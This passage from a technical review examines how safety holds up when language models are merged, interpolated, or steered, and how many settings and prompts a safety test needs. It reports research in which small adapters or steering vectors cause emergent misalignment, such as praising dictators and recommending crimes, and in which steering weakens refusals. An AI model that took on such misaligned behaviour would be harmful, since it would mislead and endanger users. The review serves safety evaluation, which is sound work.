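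The effect of the maths skill depended on the starting model. Mistral-7B, which already failed on 48% of requests, got worse with either skill, with failure rates between 51% and 65%. Qwen and Llama seemed to become safer at every setting when the researchers added maths, with failure rates as low as 9% and 7%. Many of the changed verdicts involved requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and a separate check for word-for-word copying showed that the apparent gain was mostly a scoring error.

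Scoring errors can also make a merged model look worse. *CORAM* (2026), a paper on a merging method, compares two merged models on 250 safe prompts, including "How do I blow up a balloon?" A classifier counted 137 of one model's answers as refusals, compared with 24 for the other. The first model drifted into a mixture of languages, which the classifier mistook for refusing. Blending can produce garbled text that neither parent would write, so a classifier that is accurate on the parents may misjudge blends of them.

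Ma and colleagues also tested some of the models with adversarial prompts. The maths merges based on Qwen and Llama had looked about equally safe on the fixed requests, but under one type of attack, 28% to 38% of attempts succeeded against the Qwen merges and at most 12% against the Llama ones. A failure-rate curve for ordinary requests may therefore be a poor guide to the curve for adversarial ones.

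Someone can also make a merge unsafe on purpose, so good results with trustworthy parents don't carry over to models from unknown sources.

### The safety basin

Some earlier experiments tested how far a model's weights can move before it stops being safe. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) changed the weights of four open chat models in random directions, by increasing amounts. They took 20 steps in each direction and gave the model the same 80 harmful requests at every step. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases.

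All four models stayed about as safe as the original when their weights changed slightly, but past a certain point, a little more change made their safety collapse. Peng's group calls the safe region around a model its "safety basin". General ability declined gradually, so testing it would give little warning that a model was near the edge of its basin.

Peng's group also interpolated between the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, and found that safety was flat near the chat model. This seems to conflict with the 28-point drop on ToxiGen in the first tenth of the way back to Gemma's base model, but the models are different, and refusing a harmful request is a different skill from recognizing a hateful statement. Peng's group ran the sweep twice, once with the chat format at every point and once without it. The format affected even the base model, which sometimes repeated the safety instructions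 that came with it, and the keyword count treated these repetitions as refusals.

Calling the basin "flat" is also imprecise, because the test used only 80 prompts. A model that fails on 2% of requests would pass all 80 about a fifth of the time. The basin is therefore good evidence about large collapses in safety, but not about small increases in the failure rate.

Later work found that the basin is much wider in some directions than in others. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defined the alignment direction as the difference in weights between an aligned model and its unaligned base. It also found a harmful direction, almost at right angles to the first, by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 10 to 500 harmful examples. The model stayed safe when its weights moved far in the alignment direction, but quickly became unsafe when they moved in the harmful one.

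This limits what a developer can learn from a sweep between a chat model and its base. Such a sweep follows the alignment direction, along which safety survives comparatively large weight changes. Blending the same chat model with a version fine-tuned by someone else moves the weights in another direction, and safety might fail after a much smaller change. A developer therefore has to test each pair of parent models separately.

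Peng and colleagues also found that adversarial prompts other researchers had designed to defeat a particular model became much less effective after a slight change to its weights. This makes blends harder to test. If a developer tests a blend with prompts that defeat its parent models, the blend may look safer than its parents merely because nobody has yet designed prompts against it.

### Two kinds of safety training in one blend

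A blend of two safety-trained models can still lose a safety skill. In the experiment described at the beginning, Choudhary and colleagues took a plain average of a model that grades harm and one that refuses. The blend kept refusing but lost most of its ability to grade harm. Three other merging methods did no better. Across all four methods, the blends refused 81.1% to 85.3% of adversarial prompts and graded harm with at most 12.9% accuracy.

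There are four grades, so random guessing would score about 25% if the grades were equally common. Scoring well below that suggests the blends often gave no valid grade, perhaps because they refused to answer.

The researchers attribute the imbalance to the different sizes of the two weight changes. Training the refusing model used about 262,000 examples and training the grading model about 9,000. The refusal training moved the weights of each layer four to five times as far, so an equal blend contains more of the refusal change than of the grading change. With the grading model at λ = 0, the two changes would be equally large at about λ = 0.17 to 0.2. The blended model might still be able to grade there, but Choudhary's group tested only λ = 0.5 and left a sweep of other values to future work.

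A repeat of the experiment used only 9,000 refusal examples. With plain averaging, the grading score was still just 10.5%, and refusals dropped to 58.8%, which suggests that the number of examples doesn't fully explain the loss of grading ability. Only DARE-TIES, a method that randomly discards part of each weight change before merging, recovered some of that ability, scoring 20.0%. But its refusals fell to 29.2%, from 85.3% with the full set of refusal examples, when it had refused more than any other method. A developer therefore can't assume that a merging method that kept one safety property will do so again after the parents are retrained.

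### Merges that kept their safety scores

*BYOL* reports the most encouraging results. Its developers trained Gemma-3 models on Chichewa and on Māori, which lowered the models' safety scores, and then merged each one with the original tuned model.

| Model | ToxiGen (higher is better) | BBQ, a test of social bias (higher is better) | RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned Gemma-3, 4B | 81.5 | 59.3 | 0.35 |
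| Chichewa model, 4B | 42.5 | 48.7 | 4.79 |
| Merged, 4B | 77.6 | 54.3 | 1.44 |
| Tuned Gemma-3, 12B | 86.2 | 67.4 | 0.21 |
| Chichewa model, 12B | 60.6 | 54.4 | 4.26 |
| Merged, 12B | 86.5 | 70.6 | 0.85 |

The Chichewa model has 60% of the weight in the merged models, yet nearly all their scores are closer to the tuned model's. For example, if scores changed linearly with the weighting, the smaller merged model would score 58 on ToxiGen instead of 77.6. The Māori merges follow the same pattern.

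*BYOL* describes the merged models as close matches for the tuned ones. This is fair for ToxiGen, but less so for RealToxicityPrompts, which does test what a model writes. On that test, both merged models have about four times the toxicity score of the tuned parent. All three tests are also in English, although the merge is meant to serve speakers of Chichewa or Māori, and its developers warn that safety in English may not carry over. They report safety only for the setting they chose, so the results don't show how safe the merged models would be at 0.5 or 0.7.

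Blends of direct-answering and reasoning models, like those that DAMI uses, also provide evidence of gradual change. *MI-Distillation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested such blends on maths problems, using models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The length of the written reasoning changed smoothly with λ. The reasoning of smaller models trained on the blends' answers also varied smoothly in length. The paper did not evaluate safety.

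In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) blended the Instruct (λ = 0) and Thinking (λ = 1) versions of Qwen3-4B and found three stages as λ increased. Below λ = 0.4, answers got longer on most tests but almost never contained a separate reasoning section. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the share of answers with such a section jumped from about 1% to 100% on competition maths. Above 0.6, answers kept getting longer, but the best scores changed little.

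Wu's group regard this pattern as consistent and predictable, and they found it in two other model families or sizes as well. But the changes are not gradual, and they don't always stay between the parents:

| λ | IFEval accuracy | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.5% | 1,174 |
| 0.2 | 79.7% | 4,933 |
| 0.4 | 70.2% | 6,492 |
| 0.5 | 68.8% | 2,932 |
| 0.6 | 85.9% | 1,445 |
| 0.8 | 86.9% | 1,556 |
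| 1 | 86.6% | 2,091 |

At λ = 0.5, the blend's instruction-following accuracy is almost 15 points below the worse parent's. At 0.4, the blend writes more than three times as much as either parent. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy partly to prompts that limit the length of the answer. They also tried twelve combinations of sampling settings at λ = 0.4, and accuracy stayed between 69.7% and 71.3%, so an unlucky choice of settings doesn't explain the dip.

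For a larger Qwen3 model, the middle stage ran from about λ = 0.5 to 0.8. A developer who expected it to settle down above 0.6, as the smaller model did, would be wrong. This matters to a company that reads a model's reasoning to catch dangerous plans, for example, because at λ = 0.5 about 40% of the smaller model's answers to the competition problems had no separate reasoning section.

Wu's group also blended only some of the layers. When they applied λ = 0.8 to the first 12 of the model's 36 layers and left the rest as in the Instruct model, accuracy on the competition problems was 42.5%, below both the Instruct model (46.6%) and the Thinking model (80.4%). A product that lets each part of the network have its own λ has many more settings to test, and some may be worse than both parents.

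### What sweeps at steps of 0.1 can show

Wu's dip of almost 15 points is the only clear case in these sweeps of a blend being worse than both of its parents. The WMDP peaks are much smaller.

A developer can also use a sweep to decide which settings to test next. If a safety score drops by 28 points between λ = 1 and λ = 0.9, the developer can test 0.95, see which half contains the drop, and test the middle of that half. Five such tests would locate a single abrupt change to within about 0.003. This works only for changes the sweep has detected, so it would miss a failure that starts and ends between two tested settings.

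It is still unclear whether refusals can fail over such a narrow stretch. Peng's group tested many settings but used only 80 prompts, and Ma's group used 400 prompts but tested only five settings above zero. Either experiment could easily have missed a failure that affects 1% of requests over a twentieth of the range. Hu's sweep had smaller steps than Ma's and probably more questions, but it didn't test refusals.

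Smaller steps also don't help if the evaluation is faulty. When the parents are very similar, an easy check is to repeat the sweep with spherical blends. The two methods should then produce almost the same model at each setting, so a large difference in their scores, like the one on IFEval, is a reason for the developer to inspect the test before drawing conclusions about the model.

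## Experiments that turn one change up or down

When a blend of two models fails, the cause is hard to find because the parents differ in everything their training changed. Some researchers instead take one model, add one small change and vary only its strength. If behaviour jumps at some strength, they know which change was responsible, and they can compare its effect with that of a random change of the same size.

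### Two ways to vary one change

One way is to scale an adapter. The smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, changes a weight matrix W by adding the product of a column of numbers b and a row aᵀ:

W(λ) = W + λbaᵀ

As with a task vector, λ = 1 gives the adapted model as trained, and values between 0 and 1 are ordinary weight interpolation.

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next. Researchers first compute a steering vector v, often by averaging the difference between the activations for two contrasting sets of text. While the model runs, they add a multiple of v to the activations h at a chosen layer:

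h(λ) = h + λv

Here λ = 1 has no special meaning, since there is no second trained model at that setting.

In both designs, doubling λ doubles what the change adds at the point where it enters the network, but it may not double the effect on the model's behaviour.

Some systems rely on intermediate strengths. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a safety adapter whose strength varies with how risky each prompt looks, much as DAMI's blend varies with the query.

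### Emergent misalignment from a single adapter

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts the original case, in which training on insecure code led a model to praise dictators and recommend crimes.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change that could cause such misalignment. They found that one rank-1 adapter in one of the 48 layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was enough. With an adapter trained on bad medical advice, 16% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. The figure was 21.5% for risky financial advice and 9.5% for advice on extreme sports. More than 99.5% of the answers were still coherent.

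The adapter's direction rotated suddenly during training. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarizes the finding by saying that the model learns the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, and that the transition also appears in how misalignment responds to scaling. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) also describes abrupt changes in behaviour, both as training continues and as the adapter's magnitude changes.

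Each training step produces a new adapter with its own a and b, whereas scaling a finished adapter changes only its size. A customer who changes the scale therefore can't cause the rotation, but can cause a jump. The effect of scaling still depends on the adapter's direction, so a developer who sweeps λ on an early version of an adapter has to repeat the sweep after further training.

### An adapter with a smooth trade-off

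Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, report that behaviour changed more gradually. They trained one adapter on stories and advice that follow the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's model, and another on similar documents about careful work, with no ethical content. They then subtracted the second adapter from the first and added the difference to Qwen3.5-4B at various strengths.

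At λ = 1, the model resisted about 30 percentage points more of the adversarial conversations, but it refused 10 to 18 points more of the harmless requests. Across the tested strengths, willingness to answer harmless requests fell smoothly as resistance rose.

The trade-off curve is good evidence that the adapter's drawbacks and benefits change together, but weaker evidence that either changes gradually with the adapter's strength, λ. The curve plots one outcome against the other, so λ is on neither axis. If both outcomes jumped between two neighbouring values of λ, the points could still lie on a smooth curve, with a wide gap where the jump occurred. A developer would need to plot each outcome against λ to see how abrupt the change was.

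### Misalignment as the strength rises

Nadaf steered the same 14-billion-parameter model that Turner's group used. The steering directions came from comparing the model's activations on prompts that described the speaker as reckless with its activations on prompts that described the speaker as careful. At five increasing strengths, starting from zero, the share of misaligned answers was 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. A random vector of the same size caused no misalignment at any strength, so the effect depended on the direction of the steering vector, not just its size.

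The misalignment rate rises faster at each step, but Nadaf summarizes it with a straight line with a slope of 2.21, which is consistent with strengths spaced 0.05 apart. The fitted line would give a rate of about 14% at the middle strength, where the measured rate was 5.6%, and about −8% at zero strength. The slope is a fair test of whether misalignment increases with strength, but it doesn't show where the increase begins. The measured rate crosses 1% between the second and third strengths, which a developer with a 1% limit would need to know.

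Cao and colleagues found a response that rises and then falls. They computed a steering vector from the difference between Qwen3.5-27B and a copy fine-tuned on insecure code, then gave the steered model 313 harmful requests. The share of answers that were both harmful and coherent was:

| Strength | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and coherent | 0.3% | 8.6% | 37.4% | 12.8% | 0% |

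Testing only strengths 1 and 5 would show almost no failures and miss the 37% failure rate between them. Failures are rare at strength 5 because the model is broken, not because it is safe. Only four of its 313 answers made sense at that strength. At strength 3, by comparison, 63 answers made sense, and 40 of those were harmful. These studies score coherence separately because a failure rate can fall when the model stops producing usable text.

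The rate more than quadruples between strengths 2 and 2.5, but Cao's group caution that results at five strengths don't establish a sudden transition. The rate also depends on more than strength. At strength 3 on the same four layers, the study reports 23% in its main comparison and 34% in a comparison of layers. The number of tokens steered may explain the difference.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a finer grid of 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, but for each direction it took the misalignment score only at the highest strength that kept incoherent output to 10% or less. This is a sensible way to find out what a direction can do, but it doesn't show how the score changes with strength.

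### When the judge creates the jump

Most of these misalignment rates depend on cut-offs. In Nadaf's experiments, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the reported rate depends on both cut-offs together.

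Nadaf also found that the judge used only about ten different alignment scores. The misalignment rate mostly counted how often the judge gave one particular score. If answers became slightly worse as λ rose, many of their scores could drop from just above the cut-off to just below it at about the same λ, and the rate would jump even though the answers had changed only a little.

Nadaf also used a measure without a cut-off, which was how much probability the model gave to a fixed set of misaligned answers compared with aligned ones. If this measure changes gradually where the misalignment rate jumps, the cut-off is a likely cause of the jump.

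### Steering that weakens refusal by accident

A steering vector can affect safety even when it was made for another purpose. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards or away from traits such as openness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They used multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. The share of unsafe answers usually changed by less than 15 points on plain harmful requests, but on adversarial ones it rose by as much as 57 points or fell by as much as 50, depending on the trait and the model.

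To explain these differences, they computed each model's refusal direction, the average difference between its activations for harmful and harmless requests. They then measured its overlap with each steering vector by cosine similarity, which is negative when the two point in broadly opposite directions. Unsafe answers generally became more common with vectors that pointed away from refusal and rarer with vectors that pointed towards it. In one adversarial test, overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest model.

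What the overlap explained, however, was a slope calculated from the two end multipliers:

slope = (r(1.5) − r(−1.5)) / 3

The five multipliers in between don't affect this slope, so it can be the same for a steady rise, a sudden step and a curve with a peak in the middle.

*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) reports the change at every multiplier for three models, averaged over three traits. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on plain harmful requests and on one adversarial set, in percentage points relative to the unsteered model. The "corrected" columns are for vectors with a harmful component removed.

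| Multiplier | Plain, original | Plain, corrected | Adversarial, original | Adversarial, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.3 | −0.7 | +19.0 | 0.0 |
| −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.6 | +2.8 | 0.0 |
| −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| +1.0 | +8.0 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| +1.5 | +24.4 | +2.9 | +13.8 | 0.0 |

On plain requests, the original vectors have almost no effect up to +0.5 and then quickly become dangerous. A straight line between the two ends would predict a rise of 16 points at +0.5, but the measured rise was 0.4. On the adversarial set, steering in either direction makes the model less safe, which resembles the safety basins Peng's group found for weights. The slope formula gives −1.7 here, which wrongly suggests that positive steering makes the model slightly safer.

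Other models respond more steadily. On a different adversarial set, the change for Qwen2.5-7B rose at every step, from −17.0 points at a setting of −1.5 to +27.3 points at +1.5, and a straight line describes the trend reasonably well.

Steps of 0.5 are too wide to show whether the Llama model's refusals fail suddenly somewhere above +0.5 or weaken at an accelerating rate. Averaging the results for the three vectors also makes this harder to see, because if each vector caused a sudden failure at a different strength, the average would change more gradually than the result for any one vector.

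### Removing the safety cost

To make the corrected vectors, Li and Kasneci searched for one direction to remove from each steering vector. They aimed to restore the model's refusals of harmful requests while limiting both the loss of the intended effect and any increase in refusals of harmless requests.

Averaged over seven kinds of test, Llama gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time without steering. At a multiplier of 1, the rate was 12.5% with the original vectors and 2.3% with the corrected ones. Removing only the standard refusal direction left the rate at 10.8%. On average, the corrected vectors kept between 88% (one Qwen model) and 113% (Llama) of their intended effect.

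They searched at small multipliers, ±0.5 or ±0.25, because they expected the response there to be roughly linear. The correction also worked at larger multipliers, up to 1.5 in either direction, where the corrected vectors never raised the rate of unsafe answers by more than 4.6 points in their tests. This is encouraging for fixing a whole range by working on a few settings, although a rise of 4.6 points would still break a strict limit.

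The separation is only partial. In one experiment with Llama, removing the limit on refusals of harmless requests increased those refusals by 13 points, and removing both limits increased them by 50.

### Turning refusal up

Strengthening refusal does not always make a model safer. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that in two small Qwen models, refusals of unsafe requests rose as steering towards refusal became stronger, peaked at a strength of about 0.3 to 0.5, then fell to near zero. This is probably because strong steering disrupts the models' processing, so some of the responses that replaced refusals may be nonsense rather than harmful answers.

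*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found only increases in refusal, for both harmful and harmless requests, but it tested just three strengths on one model and four on another. Any collapse may occur beyond the range it tested.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how much steering it takes to get a noticeable effect. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate directions, called features. For each feature linked to refusal, they recorded the lowest tested strength that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 points on 100 prompts. The median was 3 to 5, depending on the model and layer.

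This number is a threshold by definition, since even a perfectly linear response has to cross 10 points somewhere. It is also imprecise, because the only strengths tested were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. A recorded value of 5 means only that the feature was short of 10 points at 3 and had crossed them by 5. Khan and colleagues tested only positive steering, so their results don't show how much negative steering it takes to weaken refusal.

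The study helps explain why the crossing point varies. Features that point in nearly the same direction as many others tended to need less steering, probably because steering one also activates its neighbours. Researchers can calculate how closely the features align from the autoencoder's weights before steering.

To choose an adapter's strength, *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) tests scales of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and accepts one only if that scale and every smaller tested scale stay within a limit on lost task performance. A developer could apply the same rule to safety. It would reject a scale that passed a safety test if any smaller tested scale had failed, but it would not catch failures at untested scales.

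### From one change to two safe parents

Few of these experiments use two parents that both passed a safety test. Many add a change already known to be harmful, so they show how a safe model becomes unsafe, not whether a failure can appear between two safe ones. The sweep by Cao and colleagues has low rates at both ends, but it is not a real exception because the model at strength 5 is broken and would fail any test of usefulness.

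Varying one change also can't show how two changes interact. Nadaf trained four adapters on bad examples, each from a different subject, and added them together without further training. Three of the four adapters each raised the probability of misaligned answers more than the combined adapter did. The interaction reduced the harm here, but this could not have been predicted from sweeps of the separate adapters, and combining other changes might increase the harm.

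Suppose that a developer fine-tunes one original model W in two ways, with weight changes Δ₁ and Δ₂, and blends the results. The blend is

W + (1 − λ)Δ₁ + λΔ₂

Scaling each change by itself tests models of the form W + sΔ₁ and W + sΔ₂. Unless the two changes point in the same or opposite directions, these sweeps include the two parents but none of the blends between them.

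## How many settings and prompts a test must cover

Most of the sweeps described so far tested between five and about twenty settings, often with only a few hundred prompts at each. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the failure rate can change with the setting, and on how rare a failure the developer wants to rule out.

### How far apart the tested settings can be

Suppose the failure rate r(λ) changes by at most L per unit of λ. If L = 0.1, for example, turning the dial from one end to the other changes the rate by at most 10 percentage points. Suppose also that every tested setting is below the limit by a margin of at least m. If neighbouring tested settings are a distance h apart, every setting between them is within h/2 of a tested one, so its failure rate is at most Lh/2 higher than the rate there. It therefore stays within the limit as long as Lh/2 is no more than m, or

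h ≤ 2m/L

With a margin of 1 percentage point and L = 0.1, steps of 0.2 are small enough, so six settings cover the range from λ = 0 to 1. If the rate can rise by 80 points over an interval of 0.05, L is 0.8/0.05 = 16, and the test needs steps of 0.00125, or 801 settings. If the 28-point change on ToxiGen between λ = 0.9 and 1 is real, L is at least 2.8 for that score, which requires steps of about 0.007.

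Stricter limits also need smaller steps, because the margin can't be larger than the limit. If the limit is 0.1%, even a model that never fails at the tested settings has a margin of only 0.1 percentage points. With L = 0.1, that requires steps of 0.02.

The rule works only if the developer knows L or an upper bound on it. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, study the general problem of certifying the highest value of an unknown function. They assume a known L for most of their results but note that its exact value is rarely known in practice.

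Estimating L from the steepest slope between neighbouring settings in the sweep gives only a lower bound. A failure rate can't change by more than 100 points, so steps of 0.1 can't show a slope above 10, even if L is 16. If all eleven tested settings had the same failure rate, the estimate would be zero, and a single test would be enough under the rule.

*Regret analysis of the Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (2020) describes methods that use some of their tests to estimate L. More tests improve the estimate, but it still can't reflect a steep stretch that lies between tested settings. The developer needs another basis for L, such as how the models are blended. If the system picks one parent at random for each conversation, the failure rate changes linearly with the setting, and L is the difference between the parents' rates. With weight interpolation, a bound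 on L would have to come from an analysis of the weights.

In some software, performance changes so abruptly between settings that no useful L exists. In *Learning to Branch*, Balcan, Dick and colleagues (2018) studied programs that solve scheduling and similar problems by splitting them into smaller ones. A setting from 0 to 1 controls how two scores are blended to decide where to split. For any fixed list of settings, the researchers constructed families of problems on which every listed setting needs an exponentially large search, while infinitely many unlisted settings need only a tiny one. Safety testers worry about the opposite case, where untested settings are worse than tested ones, but here too, results at the tested settings don't predict results at the others.

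### How many prompts each setting needs

So far, the calculation has treated the failure rate at a tested setting as known, but a test only estimates it. If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so a test with no failures shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

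Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 prompts at a single setting. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of test prompts and finds that even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, is too small for this. A model with no failures on that set could still have a failure rate of 0.14%. A limit of 1% takes only 299 prompts, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many.

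If a developer runs such a test at eleven settings, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 55%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% equally among the settings. Each setting then needs about 5,400 prompts, which makes about 59,000 answers in total. The developer can use the same prompts at every setting, because the correction doesn't assume that the results are independent. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses the correction to select model settings that meet a chosen limit. Any setting that passes is usable, regardless of the results at the others.

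A developer who will release the dial only if every setting passes can use fewer prompts. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, considers products that must meet several standards at once, such as upholstery fabric that must be strong, colourfast and fire-resistant. He proves that each test can then allow the full 5% chance of a wrong pass. If one setting breaks the limit, the developer wrongly releases the dial only if that setting passes its own test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. So about 3,000 prompts at each setting are enough, or 33,000 answers in total.

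Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a procedure that needs only 3,000 prompts per setting but can approve part of the dial. The developer fixes an order in advance, for example from the harmless end to the helpful end, tests the settings in that order, stops at the first one that doesn't pass, and approves every setting before it. The procedure can approve a bad setting only if the first bad setting in the order passes, which again has at most a 5% chance. But one unlucky result near the harmless end prevents the approval of every later setting.

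With tests this strict, a dial can easily fail through bad luck even when its failure rate is well below the limit. Suppose a dial fails on 0.01% of prompts at every setting, a tenth of the limit. If the developer uses 3,000 fresh prompts at each of eleven settings, there is about a 96% chance of at least one failure, and the dial would not pass. Allowing one failure at each setting would help, but the developer would then need about 4,700 prompts per setting instead of 3,000.

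If the failure rate must stay within ε and none of the n prompts fails at any tested setting, sampling error uses about 3/n of the margin, leaving about ε − 3/n for changes between settings. The total number of answers is smallest when sampling error and changes between settings each get ε/2. The range is then divided into steps of width ε/L, where L is the most the failure rate can change per unit of the setting. Each step is tested at its midpoint with about 6/ε prompts. The table shows how much testing is needed to release the whole range with 95% confidence.

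| Limit | L | Settings | Prompts at each | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 10 | 598 | 5,980 |
| 1% | 16 | 1,600 | 598 | 956,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 100 | 5,990 | 599,000 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 16,000 | 5,990 | 95,840,000 |

The total is about 6L/ε², so a limit ten times as strict needs a hundred times as many answers. Collecting six thousand answers and scoring them with an automatic judge would be easy, but 96 million would be impractical for most developers, and all 96 million answers would have to be safe.

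These numbers apply if the prompts are drawn independently from the kind of use the limit covers. Three thousand slight rewordings of thirty requests would be much weaker evidence. The failure rate also depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its tokens. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that repeated runs of the same prompts produced more failures at higher temperatures. A safety claim should therefore specify the temperature as well as λ.

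*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that the verdict on a single answer from Llama-3.1-8B matched the majority verdict on 20 answers for only 92.5% of prompts, and recommends at least three answers per prompt. This is good advice for finding which prompts are dangerous, but one answer to each of 3,000 different prompts gives a better estimate of the overall failure rate than three answers to each of 1,000, because it covers more kinds of request.

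### Random settings and averages

A developer who doesn't know L can choose the settings at random. If a share s of the range is bad, the number of random settings needed to keep the chance of missing it below δ is

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − s))

*Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* applies this formula to control systems with uncertain parameters. For a 95% chance of hitting a bad window of width 0.01, N is 299 random settings. On a single dial, even spacing needs fewer settings, since 100 of them at 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on are certain to hit the window. With either method, each setting also needs enough prompts to reveal the failure. If the model fails on 10% of prompts inside the window, 30 prompts have about a 96% chance of producing at least one failure.

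Neither plan rules out a narrower window, and an example from Bai and colleagues shows what random settings can miss. They took a system with four uncertain parameters, drew 4,603 random combinations and found it stable at every one. They concluded, with 99% confidence, that at most 0.1% of combinations are unstable. But they knew from the equations that the system isn't stable when its first parameter is exactly 0.01, whatever the others are. These combinations form a slice with no thickness, so random draws almost never land on it. The conclusion about the share of bad combinations is still correct, but we can infer little from it about the worst combination.

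Drawing a new random setting for every prompt would require even less testing. About 3,000 answers without a failure would then bound the average failure rate over the whole dial at 0.1%. But the failure rate can be high over part of the dial even when the average is low, as in the chatbot example at the beginning. If the average is a, up to a fraction a/t of the settings can have a failure rate of t, so an average of 0.1% allows a rate of 10% over a hundredth of the dial.

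The average does limit the worst setting if the developer knows L, because a high peak then has to have some width. The narrowest possible peak is at one end of the dial and has the shape of a right-angled triangle, which gives

highest r(λ) ≤ √(2aL)

With a = 0.1%, the worst setting could fail on 1.4% of prompts if L = 0.1, and on 18% if L = 16.

### One set of prompts for every setting

Learning theory provides a way to bound the failure rate at every setting without knowing L. The bound depends on how many times each prompt's outcome switches between safe and unsafe as λ goes from 0 to 1. Suppose no prompt's outcome switches more than K times. With n prompts, there are at most nK switches in total, which divide the range of λ into at most nK + 1 intervals. All n outcomes stay the same within an interval, so the test can produce at most nK + 1 different sets of results, even though there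 are infinitely many settings.

Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues (2019), in *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?*, use this idea to study software with adjustable settings, such as programs that line up DNA sequences. They bound the gap between the average result on a sample and the true average at every setting at once. Up to a constant factor, and leaving out logarithmic terms, the gap for a pass-or-fail outcome is at most

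√((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here δ is the chance that the bound is wrong, and d is the largest number of prompts for which the dial can produce every possible combination of passes and failures. Since d prompts have 2ᵈ combinations and the dial can produce at most dK + 1, d can't exceed 5 when K is 10, or 9 when K is 100. Prompts that switch often therefore add surprisingly little to the size of the test.

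For tests without failures, a sharper bound is available. By a standard result in learning theory, the chance that some setting has a failure rate above ε although none of the n prompts fails there is at most

2(2nK + 1) · 2^(−εn/2)

With K = 10 and a limit of 0.1%, the bound drops to 5% at about 50,500 prompts, roughly 17 times as many as one setting needs. With K = 100, it reaches 5% at about 57,600 prompts. The bound holds even if the failure rate changes very abruptly, so such a change doesn't increase the number of prompts needed.

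The main difficulty is that the developer has to know each prompt's outcome at every setting, and running the prompts on a grid doesn't provide this. Suppose every prompt fails between λ = 0.62 and λ = 0.68 and is safe everywhere else. Each prompt switches only twice, so K is 2, but a sweep in steps of 0.1 would find no failures. For the problem-solving software in *Learning to Branch*, a program can divide the range into intervals within which behaviour stays the same. Doing this for a language model would mean finding every value of λ at which an answer changes from safe to unsafe.

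The developer also needs a value for K. The model must give the same answer each time at a fixed setting, which is possible if the developer fixes the random numbers used to choose tokens and counts them as part of the prompt. Even then, a long answer involves many token choices, and a small change in λ can alter any of them, so K could be very large.

*Sample complexity of data-driven tuning of model hyperparameters in neural networks* (Balcan, Nguyen and Sharma, 2025) extends the theory to neural networks with a setting that blends two activation functions, the simple non-linear steps between layers. The networks are retrained at each setting, and a tiny change in the setting can lead to completely different weights. The paper can still bound the number of jumps and peaks if performance on a given task is made up of polynomial pieces in the setting and the weights. A blend of two finished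 models is easier to analyse in one respect, because it isn't retrained. But language models also use functions such as softmax, which aren't polynomials, and the paper gives no value of K for models that use them.

### Searching for the worst setting

A developer who knows L can run fewer tests by choosing each setting based on earlier results. If the model at a tested setting is below the limit by m, every setting within m/L of it is also within the limit, so a test with a large margin covers a wide range of settings.

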